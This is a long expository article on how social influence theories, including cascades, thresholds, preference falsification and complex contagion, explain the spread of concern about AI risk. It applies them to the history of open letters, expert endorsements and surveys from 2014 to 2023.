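# How social influence shapes public attitudes to AI risk

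## How other people's views change our own

Social influence is the effect that other people's words and actions have on what a person thinks, says and does. It matters to public attitudes to AI risk, the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. No such catastrophe has happened, the arguments about whether one could are technical and contested, and few people have the time or training to check them. So people judge the danger partly by watching others, including friends, scientists, celebrities, clergy, employees of AI companies and, through polls, the wider public. In the 2010s, the people who worried about AI risk were mainly small circles of researchers and donors. By autumn 2026, much of the public worried about it too. It is unclear how much this happened because people influenced one another and how much because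 they responded to events or arguments.

Most of the theory on this question comes from sociology, economics and social psychology. Much of it is decades older than the public debate about AI and was written with riots, revolutions and chemical scares in mind.

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, for instance that AI is dangerous. Salience is how important an issue is to that person compared with other issues. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Someone may think AI is dangerous, worry much more about paying the rent, and assume the neighbours would find the worry about AI silly. Measuring all three takes separate survey questions, and the answer to one can change without the others changing. Social proof means taking what other people believe or do as evidence of what is true or sensible. Because it depends on what a person thinks others believe,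 it can influence that person just as strongly when they are wrong about others' beliefs.

### Information and pressure

People follow others because the others may know something, or because disagreeing with them may have unpleasant consequences. These reasons are hard to tell apart because they often produce the same behaviour. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the first informational influence, which means accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and the second normative influence, which means conforming to what another person expects. Either can occur alone. A person can repeat a view she disbelieves in order to fit in, or learn from an opponent she doesn't want to please.

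Deutsch and Gerard's experiment used a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch and described in Scientific American's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A participant has to say which of three lines matches a given line. The answer is easy to see, but the other people in the room secretly work for the experimenter, and in 12 rounds out of 18 they all name the same wrong line. Deutsch and Gerard put 101 students at New York University through two such series and varied the setting. Students who sat face to face with the rest of the group gave its wrong answer 7.1 times on average, compared with 5.9 times for students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. The experimenters told another set of students, also behind partitions, that they were a team competing with other teams for theatre tickets, and the average rose to 12.5. This is odd on its face, since every wrong answer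 hurt the team's chances. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned, without prompting, feeling obliged to the others.

Privacy therefore reduced conformity but did not end it. Some of the remaining conformity was presumably informational, but the experiment can't show how much, because many students had not realized that their answers were anonymous. Having students write down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's reduced conformity more than privacy did. Among the face-to-face students who did this, those who used an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect followed the group 1.7 times on average, and those who signed the sheet and knew they would hand it in followed it 2.5 times.

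Informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*. Normative influence may change only what people say, so a person can agree with a worried friend about AI over dinner and with a dismissive manager the next morning. Deutsch and Gerard also hypothesized that people who are uncertain of their own judgment rely more on others, but only if the others seem less uncertain. They had no data for this hypothesis, but it suits questions like AI risk. If everyone seems equally uncertain, their agreement is weak evidence, though anyone who contradicts them still faces just as much social disapproval.

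In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the distinction from small groups to whole societies. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others appear to hold, and what they then say persuades more people. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the apparent majority view to win approval or avoid censure. The two usually reinforce each other. A mental shortcut strengthens both, because people rate an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind, and hearing others talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall. Activists, companies and officials who understand this try to start such cascades. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include environmental groups that publicised chemical contamination and corporations that publicised huge damages awards.

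Someone with little information can reasonably join an informational cascade by relying on the signals of others. But the thousandth person to join may have added nothing to what the first few knew, so a consensus that grew this way is poor evidence that the shared view is true. This applies to widespread complacency about a risk as much as to widespread alarm. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns using cascades often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. However, the cases they examine in detail are ones they judged to have ended in harmful regulation, so their article cannot show how often cascades go wrong.

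### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the threshold model that most later accounts of cascades rely on. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is about choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

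In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but no one joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey would not find a difference between the two crowds, even though a newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

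The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

because the people taking part at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the present number meets. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, whenever k people have joined, k+1 people have thresholds of k or less, so there is always one more to come. In the second crowd only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, and the count sticks at one.

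The fragility in Granovetter's artificial example does not depend on its evenly stepped thresholds. He also gave his 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. In another exercise, he drew crowds of 100 at random from an imaginary large city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. The city as a whole seems ready to riot, yet a little over half of such crowds produce one rioter or none, because the draw missed the person who would have started or continued the chain. Behavior can therefore differ considerably between towns with the same opinions, or in one town from week to week.

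Predicting a cascade therefore requires knowing the whole distribution of thresholds, especially its low end. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with turning attention from the average level of interest to that distribution. But thresholds are hard to measure before anyone has acted. Granovetter reports one early attempt, which used records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. A researcher used 18 of the villages to work out how thresholds varied with women's circumstances, then forecast uptake in the other five. The forecasts were much better than those of ordinary statistical methods when the equations explained at least half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. Even in the successful cases, some of the predictors could not have been measured in advance.

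Social ties also affect how common a behavior seems. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people there are rioting, so he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of them rioters, and counts each friend double, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. We may therefore learn little from national figures about what a given person perceives.

In the threshold model, the number of people who speak about AI risk can rise suddenly without many minds having changed, and it can stay low even when some people are close to speaking. A simpler explanation for a sudden rise is that people are reacting to the same event rather than to each other. Granovetter illustrates this with an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which many people open umbrellas at once because it has started to rain. The threshold model does not help explain cases where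 most people would act, or refuse to act, whatever others did. A burst of concern after a frightening AI incident could be a shared reaction to the incident or a cascade in which people influence one another, and the timing alone is not enough to determine which.

### Views that people keep to themselves

Granovetter took people's preferences as given and asked what they would do, while Kuran asked what happens when people hide their preferences. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) starts from the observation that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In December 1978, a month before he left, aides to the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

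Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately thinks because of social pressure. In his model, each person has a private preference, which she would reveal in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which she declares. Her choice of what to declare depends on how others would reward or punish it and on the satisfaction of being honest. She ignores its effect on the country because one voice makes almost no difference. Honesty carries real weight in her choice, and Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences. As the opposition appears to grow, the penalty for joining it falls, and those who most dislike the government speak first. This makes it safer for people who dislike it a little less to speak, and so on. Kuran's model thus produces a preference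 cascade, a rapid change in what people say in public.

In one of Kuran's worked cases, nobody openly supports the opposition, and that silence sustains itself. If people come to expect that 15% will support it, actual support falls back to zero, but if they come to expect more than 20%, support spreads to everyone. Kuran weights these shares by influence, so an army officer in the capital counts for more than a remote villager. Private discontent can grow for years without producing any open support. In the model, this growth can create the conditions for a cascade but cannot start one. A cascade starts when people change what they expect of each other, or when the rewards for taking a side change. Afterwards everyone reveals old grievances, and the upheaval looks inevitable.

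People have less reason to hide their views on AI risk than opponents of the Shah had in Iran, because the penalty for speaking openly is smaller. Open opponents of the Shah risked a great deal. In most places, a person who admits to worrying about AI might seem gullible or gloomy, and perhaps suffer a setback at work if they are in the technology industry. Anonymous polls also reveal some of what Kuran's secret ballot would, so private opinion about AI is less hidden than opinion about the Shah was. The theory fits best where people tell pollsters one thing and their colleagues another, and researchers need to measure that gap before applying the theory.

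More generally, a model in which cascades can happen is a weak reason to think that a particular upheaval was one. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which reports computer simulations designed to test Kuran's theory, treats political cascades as possible but rare. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), the writer Tom Slee objected to commentators who used cascade models, together with the role of Twitter and Facebook, to explain the Arab Spring uprisings. He argued that these explanations left out important things between Granovetter's work and the events in Cairo.

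When people hide their opinions, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but each wrongly thinks few others do. Miller (2023) stresses that the group must share the error, so one person misjudging the neighbours doesn't qualify. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) report that most students believe their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are. Granovetter retells another example from interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think stealing cars was right or much want to do it, but they stole cars together because none could say so without losing face.

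People can underestimate how many others worry about AI risk even when nobody lies. Suppose 60% of a town's residents worry about it, but only 10% ever say so. A resident with 20 acquaintances has about 12 who are worried and hears from about two of them. If she takes silence for unconcern, she will put the worried share at 10%, a sixth of the true figure. About one resident in eight will hear from nobody. Suppose also that she is worried herself and would speak up if a quarter of her acquaintances did. She will stay silent even though most of them agree with her, and they may take her silence for unconcern too. A well-publicised poll could correct the impression even if nobody's own attitude changed.

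Another possible reason for the worried residents' silence is that they seldom think about AI and have more pressing concerns. In that case, telling them how many others worry would make their second-order beliefs more accurate but change little else. Low salience and fear of embarrassment both lead to silence, but they call for different remedies, and a poll that asks only whether people are worried cannot distinguish them.

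### One contact or several

The discussion so far has considered only the number of other people, but who they are and how they are connected also matter. In a simple contagion, contact with one person is enough. Measles spreads this way, and so does the news that a famous scientist has died. In a complex contagion, a person needs contact with several others who have already adopted the belief or behaviour. Granovetter had noticed the difference in passing, remarking that some people have to hear a rumour from more than one person before they will repeat it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, by Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007), developed the idea and applied it to the shape of social networks.

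If a single friendship links two circles of friends, news can pass between them in one conversation. But a belief that each person must hear from two separate believers can't spread this way, because the person on the far side knows only one. It needs several overlapping friendships between the circles. The long, thin ties that spread information quickly through a society are therefore poor at spreading anything people hesitate to adopt. Hearing the same friend repeat himself doesn't help much either, because the listener needs a second source.

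The knowledge that some experts fear AI probably spreads as a simple contagion. Sharing that fear, or signing a petition about it, looks more like a complex contagion, though this is a guess based on the general theory. If it is right, a headline can make nearly everyone aware of the worry but persuade relatively few. People would also be more inclined to take the worry seriously if they heard it separately from a cousin, a doctor and a radio host than if they read it three times in the same newspaper.

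### How large a minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many committed people it takes to win over a majority. They recruited 194 people online and divided them at random among ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired group members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name for the face.

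The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. Their share of each group was fixed in advance and ranged from 15% to 35% across the groups. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, a majority adopted the new name. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

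The result matched a model in which each player remembers roughly the last dozen encounters and picks the name most likely to pay next time. The tipping point falls between earlier estimates of 10%, from some simulations, and 30% or even 40%, suggested by observers of women's entry into corporate leadership. There were only ten groups, but the two sets were clearly separated.

The experiment's results may not apply to politics. Players had no reason to care which name won, and they were paid for agreeing with their next partner. Someone deciding whether AI could cause a catastrophe is trying to get a fact right, and their party, job or investments may favour one answer. Random pairing also brought the confederates into contact with everybody, whereas a real minority of the same size may live in a few cities and talk mostly among themselves. The experiment had no second group of confederates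 pushing the other way, as opponents do in almost every political dispute. Centola and colleagues say that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value and that emotional attachment to existing habits can add resistance. However, when they built a bias towards the old convention into their model, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly.

The 25% refers to confederates who promoted their name in every encounter and never gave way. A quarter of the public telling a pollster that AI worries them shows much weaker commitment.

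Later laboratory work is somewhat closer to real disputes. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences shift gradually, so they do have a stake in the outcome and must weigh it against the pressure to conform.

### Who carries the message

The players in the naming game were interchangeable strangers, but outside the laboratory people listen to some messengers (the people or organizations that deliver a claim) and ignore others.

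*Personal Influence* (1955), by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, gives the standard account of how mass media and personal contacts together shape opinion. Lazarsfeld had studied voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential election and found that the campaign on radio and in print converted few of them directly, while conversations seemed to matter more. He and his colleagues proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to attentive people, whom they called opinion leaders, and from them to others who follow the news less closely. For the book, Katz and Lazarsfeld drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and with people the women named as influences. Opinion leaders came from every social level, and a woman whom others consulted about films might have no influence over their politics.

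The two-step model needs some qualification, because people usually learn of a major event directly from the media, and social media have made broadcasting harder to distinguish from conversation. The second step, conversation with other people, matters more when people decide what to make of the event. This is consistent with the idea that one contact can make people aware of something, but several are needed to convince them. It is also why later efforts to influence opinion on AI include canvassing experiments as well as advertisements.

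Credibility depends first on expertise and honesty. In a 1951 study, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but varied the named source. They attributed one, on whether an atomic submarine was feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students' opinions moved further towards an article's position when they trusted its source, but this difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

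Speakers who resemble their audience are more persuasive partly because they seem more honest. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people trust members of their own group because they have seen those members' judgments prove reliable and because they believe the members mean well. For both reasons, people may trust a familiar pastor or union official over a distant professor, even on a subject the professor knows far better. The same messenger can therefore be trusted by one audience and distrusted by another.

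The fourth ingredient is speaking against one's own interest, which can make a statement much stronger evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose an executive would call his company's product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise call it dangerous. A listener who starts out thinking safety and danger equally likely should put the chance of safety at only about 54% if he calls it safe, because he would probably have said so anyway. If he calls it dangerous, she should put the chance of danger at 80%, because he is four times as likely to say that when it is true. The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found a matching pattern in 1966. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but persuaded many people when he argued for stronger ones.

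The people with the most expertise in AI often work for the companies that sell it, so they have more to lose by warning the public than by reassuring it. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to give such a warning, as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic did in September 2026, has a claim to be believed because of that sacrifice as well as their expertise. But this inference depends on where listeners think the speaker's interest lies. Someone who thinks frightening talk advertises how powerful a product is will take an executive's warning about AI as a sales pitch and become less inclined to believe in the risk.

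## 2014 to 2022: concern spreads among researchers and donors

In the early 2010s, the people who wrote about AI risk mostly knew one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2022, concern had spread to prominent computer scientists, wealthy donors and many students. A lot of them came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The newcomers had often heard about the danger from a friend, a forum or somebody famous.

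### Respected names

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote in the British newspaper *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. That August the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. These endorsements made it harder to dismiss the worry as a hobby for cranks. People who wanted to hear from AI specialists had less reason to be impressed, because Russell was the only AI specialist among the famous names.

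In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that one of Hawking's co-authors had helped to found, published an open letter that seems to have been meant more for AI researchers. The signatories asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Tilli (2015), in *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, described signing it alongside Hawking, Musk, the astronomer Martin Rees, AI researchers and policymakers. The three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before, also signed. A researcher who had avoided the subject could now see colleagues treating safety as an ordinary part of their work.

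But the letter referred to pitfalls only in general terms and did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without expecting a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the most vocal sceptic, thought researchers should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and far off, so someone with his views could have signed sincerely.

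Musk soon gave the Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, about five times the combined yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put those budgets at roughly $1 million each. GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give, had discussed the subject informally for several years before it published that review.

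Doubters could still answer that the people who built AI systems weren't worried. The writer Ramez Naam made this case in May 2015 by quoting Michael Littman of Brown University and three other researchers. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, repeated Littman's view that predictions of computers suddenly turning on us are "simply not realistic".

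The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). It named ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. To qualify, a person had to be a full professor with heavily cited work or a respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a coming "singularity", runaway growth in machine intelligence.

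Ten names are enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher is worried, but they can't show how common the worry is, because Alexander chose them for their opinions. His criteria also covered people who expected superintelligence without fearing it, such as Hans Moravec, formerly of Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

Alexander didn't think the field was divided into two camps because, in his reading, sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, and neither wanted to ban AI research. He quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists often presented as a sceptic, as saying that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort now. The remaining disagreement was mostly about urgency, particularly whether AI might improve so abruptly that nobody would have time to prepare once the danger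 was obvious.

The list opens with the objections Alexander had met over the years. Around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. Once Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had voiced concern, people asked for real experts in the field instead. Alexander later used the phrase "respectability cascade" in a passage about contested words, which Reason quotes, and it suits this history. People with little reputation to lose can voice a strange idea first. The idea then sounds slightly less strange, so someone with a little more standing can repeat it, and eventually a professor can raise it at a conference. Granovetter's threshold model considers only how many others have acted, but in a respectability cascade it also matters who they are, so one colleague may influence a person who ignored a thousand forum posts.

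Some evidence suggests that researchers felt this kind of pressure. Russell wrote that senior people in the field who had never publicly expressed concern were privately taking the issue seriously. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, introduced his interest by admitting he might be going out on a limb among proper scientists.

Serious interest in AI risk predates 2014, so concern did not simply spread from crackpots to professors. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and Davison had taken the subject very seriously since 2006, eight years before Musk's tweet. The endorsements of 2014 and 2015 may have changed who spoke openly and whom journalists quoted more than what researchers believed.

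### Friends, forums and student groups

The effective altruism movement has repeatedly surveyed its members about how they found it. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people answered the question "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" The most common answer was personal contact, at 16%, followed by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, at 13%. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, which had more than 3,500 respondents, 22.6% cited personal contact.

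Survey respondents also reported which factors "were important" for getting involved in the movement, as opposed to hearing of it, and chose a median of three. In 2022, 58.0% chose 80,000 Hours, 44.0% chose personal contact with effective altruists and 36.8% chose EA groups, many of which are at universities. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss had reported 34.8% for personal contact. Contacts and groups mattered most to the respondents who were most involved in the movement. This is consistent with complex contagion, but also with committed members meeting more people.

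Over these years, LessWrong became less important as the place where people first heard of the movement and as a reason for getting involved. Donors paid for some of what replaced it. A reader commenting on the 2022 survey counted at least $211 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had spent on growing the part of the movement focused on the long-term future.

These percentages are about effective altruism, whose members also work on global poverty and animal welfare, so they don't show how many people a friend convinced about AI. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* also separates people whose friends persuaded them from people who already agreed with the ideas and only heard the term from friends. In the survey it draws on, 126 respondents first heard of the movement from friends, and 237 said personal contact was important in getting them into it.

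There is less evidence on people who went into AI safety itself, and it comes from similar sources. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers a survey linked to an introductory AI safety course, which the organizers announced on LessWrong. One of the survey's questions had 61 answers. Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy, collected more detailed life stories from a group about a tenth the size of the 2020 survey's. He looked for people who were likely to have been influenced recently.

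All these samples leave out people who heard the arguments and weren't persuaded. Suppose 1,000 people hear about AI risk from a friend and 50 join, while 10,000 people read a book about it and 50 join. A survey of the 100 members would find that half came through friends and half through the book, although the friends were ten times as persuasive per person reached. The survey would give the same result if the audience sizes were swapped. To measure how well personal contact works, a researcher would have to follow everyone who was approached.

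*EA Survey 2017 Series* compared its results with answers people had to give when joining a Facebook group, and the two matched closely. In the survey's subsample, 19% named personal contact. The match suggests that members described their own paths fairly consistently, but both sets of answers came from people who had joined, and a larger sample of members would have the same limitation.

### How much agreement is worth

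People who join through friends and then read the same forum don't form fully separate judgments, and a standard statistical formula shows how much less their agreement is worth. Suppose n people each estimate the danger, their errors are of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between any two of them. The effective number of independent opinions is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

To see why, let s² be the variance of one person's estimate, a measure of how far it tends to stray. The average of n correlated estimates has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent ones has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

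With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the result is about 10 independent opinions. With only 100 people it is 9.2, so the next 900 together add less than one. The result never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here, however many more people join. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If r were 0.01, the same thousand people would count as about 91 independent opinions.

Alexander's list shows where such correlation comes from. Russell's statement cites Bostrom and the researcher Steve Omohundro, who is also on the list, and Omohundro's statement cites Yudkowsky. Shane Legg of DeepMind took his doctorate at a Swiss institute where Marcus Hutter, another of the ten, had worked. People from Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Life Institute helped Alexander with the post. Two days after it appeared, Krakovna (2015) recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website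 in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. A reader who came across both posts might have mistaken them for independent sources.

The formula doesn't cover a bias that everyone shares, and averaging more opinions won't remove it. A commenter on Alexander's post compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, saying that people who are optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they could never trust anyone. Another commenter answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. This is logically right, but it rules out the reassuring experts as well as the worried ones, so people have to judge the arguments for themselves.

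Deference can still be reasonable, as it can in any informational cascade. Most people rely on specialists for their beliefs about vaccines or bridges, and a student may sensibly form her view of AI risk the same way. But it is a mistake to count her view as additional independent evidence about the risk.

Some endorsers also seem to have reached the view independently. Turing wrote, half a century before LessWrong existed, that machines could be expected to take control at some stage. Better evidence comes from surveys that select researchers by their publications rather than their opinions. *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) discusses one in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, but disagreed about whether this made it an important problem to work on. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021),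 a survey of 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences, a strong majority thought AI safety research should have priority.

Most of these researchers presumably didn't belong to the small circles where the worry began, so deference among friends can't be the whole explanation. But they had read the news like everyone else, and researchers who take the subject seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. Alexander raised the same doubt about an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

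The researcher Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's use of expert surveys and ran his own poll, which he argued refuted Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was influential because it explained the danger clearly, not because of the surveys. If so, the number of experts on each side mattered less than both sides' lists of experts implied.

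### The American public in 2018

People outside these circles were less worried. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted through the polling firm YouGov in June 2018, five years before the experts' public statements of 2023. Zhang and Dafoe worked at a centre within Bostrom's institute and received part of their funding from Good Ventures, a foundation that also supports work on AI risk.

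Each respondent judged five global risks drawn at random from a list of 15. The 573 people asked about AI gave it, on average, a 45% chance of causing widespread harm within ten years. AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest figure, according to *Appendix C* of the survey, while natural disasters got 69% and cyber attacks 68%. On an impact scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), AI scored 2.29, and only failure to address climate change scored lower.

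The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which, taken literally, imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. "Widespread harm" also covers much more than catastrophe. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical human, 12% of respondents expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Another 22% expected it to be bad on balance, and 26% expected it to be good or extremely good. So a fair number of Americans already expressed a grim view when asked directly, even though AI ranked near the bottom of the list. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the worst effects to come after the question's ten-year period.

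This was a single survey, so it can't show whether the endorsements of 2014 and 2015 had changed public opinion. In one of its experiments, respondents read short news articles about an AI arms race between the United States and China. An article that quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for more American spending on military AI. One that quoted Hawking on using AI for the good of all people had no detectable effect on respondents' policy preferences. The articles also made different arguments, so the results don't isolate the influence of either name.

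Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much confidence people had in various organizations to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% in the US military. The figure was 44% for technology companies in general but only 19% for Facebook, and 41% said they had no confidence in Facebook at all (*Appendix B*). The machine-learning researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also had a low opinion of Facebook but, unlike the public, put little trust in national militaries. Trusting an organization to build AI isn't the same as believing its warnings, but the public might have found a general and a professor about equally credible if they gave the same warning, while AI researchers might have judged them very differently.

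## 2023: experts' warnings reach the public

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, people who had mostly discussed AI risk with one another were discussing it in newspapers and on television. They relied heavily on lists of signatories to make their case.

### Two statements and a resignation

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 letter, published another open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell; Elon Musk; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.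 The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and their companies did not pause training.

Anyone could add a name online, and pranksters entered some false ones in the first days, including Yann LeCun's. The list eventually passed 33,700 names, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* calls all the signatories "experts". Public First, a polling firm, wrote of hundreds of experts, but said they demanded a pause on AI research in general, which is much more than the letter's signatories wanted.

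On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, had left Google. He wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he thought Google had behaved responsibly. He had not signed the March letter, and told the newspaper that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he resigned. So one of the most respected people in the field had kept fairly quiet because of his job. He was a persuasive messenger because he was an expert and had given up his job, although at 75 he had less to lose than a younger researcher.

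The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on 30 May. The single sentence of 22 words states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recounts that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives who had not signed in March: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

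The Center deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when many had concerns they expressed only in private. On its website, the Center said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In other words, the organizers thought there was pluralistic ignorance in their field and published the list of names to correct it.

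A chief executive who signed the March letter would have been asking his own company to stop work, whereas signing the May sentence committed him to no particular action. In Granovetter's terms, the organizers had made it easier to join, which brought in people whose thresholds had been too high two months earlier. But a signature on the May sentence also revealed less about the signer's views. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%, and people who wanted a pause could sign alongside people who would have opposed one. Signing did at least show that they were willing to use the word "extinction" in public, which the 2015 letter had avoided.

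Campaigners sometimes overstated what the signatures showed. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded that summer, said on its website that AI leaders were "unanimously sounding the alarm" and cited Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. LeCun, still a leading sceptic, had signed neither document.

### What Americans thought in April and June

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, happened to poll Americans both before and after Hinton's resignation and the May statement. The first poll took place in mid-April and is reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), which gives both 14 and 21 April as the date. The second took place on 2 and 3 June and is reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023).

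Both samples came from Prolific, a website whose members answer surveys for money. After dropping people who failed attention checks or did not finish, Elsey and Moss had 2,444 respondents in April and 2,407 in June. The June invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no reason to pick that survey over others.

Prolific's members are not a cross-section of the country, so Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification. They fitted a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then predicted an answer for each combination of these traits and weighted it by the share of American adults with that combination. If young graduates made up 30% of the sample but 10% of adults, their predicted answer would count for 10% of the estimate. This method can't correct for differences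 between Prolific's members and other people with the same traits. Elsey and Moss did try weighting by how often people use the internet, and the results barely changed.

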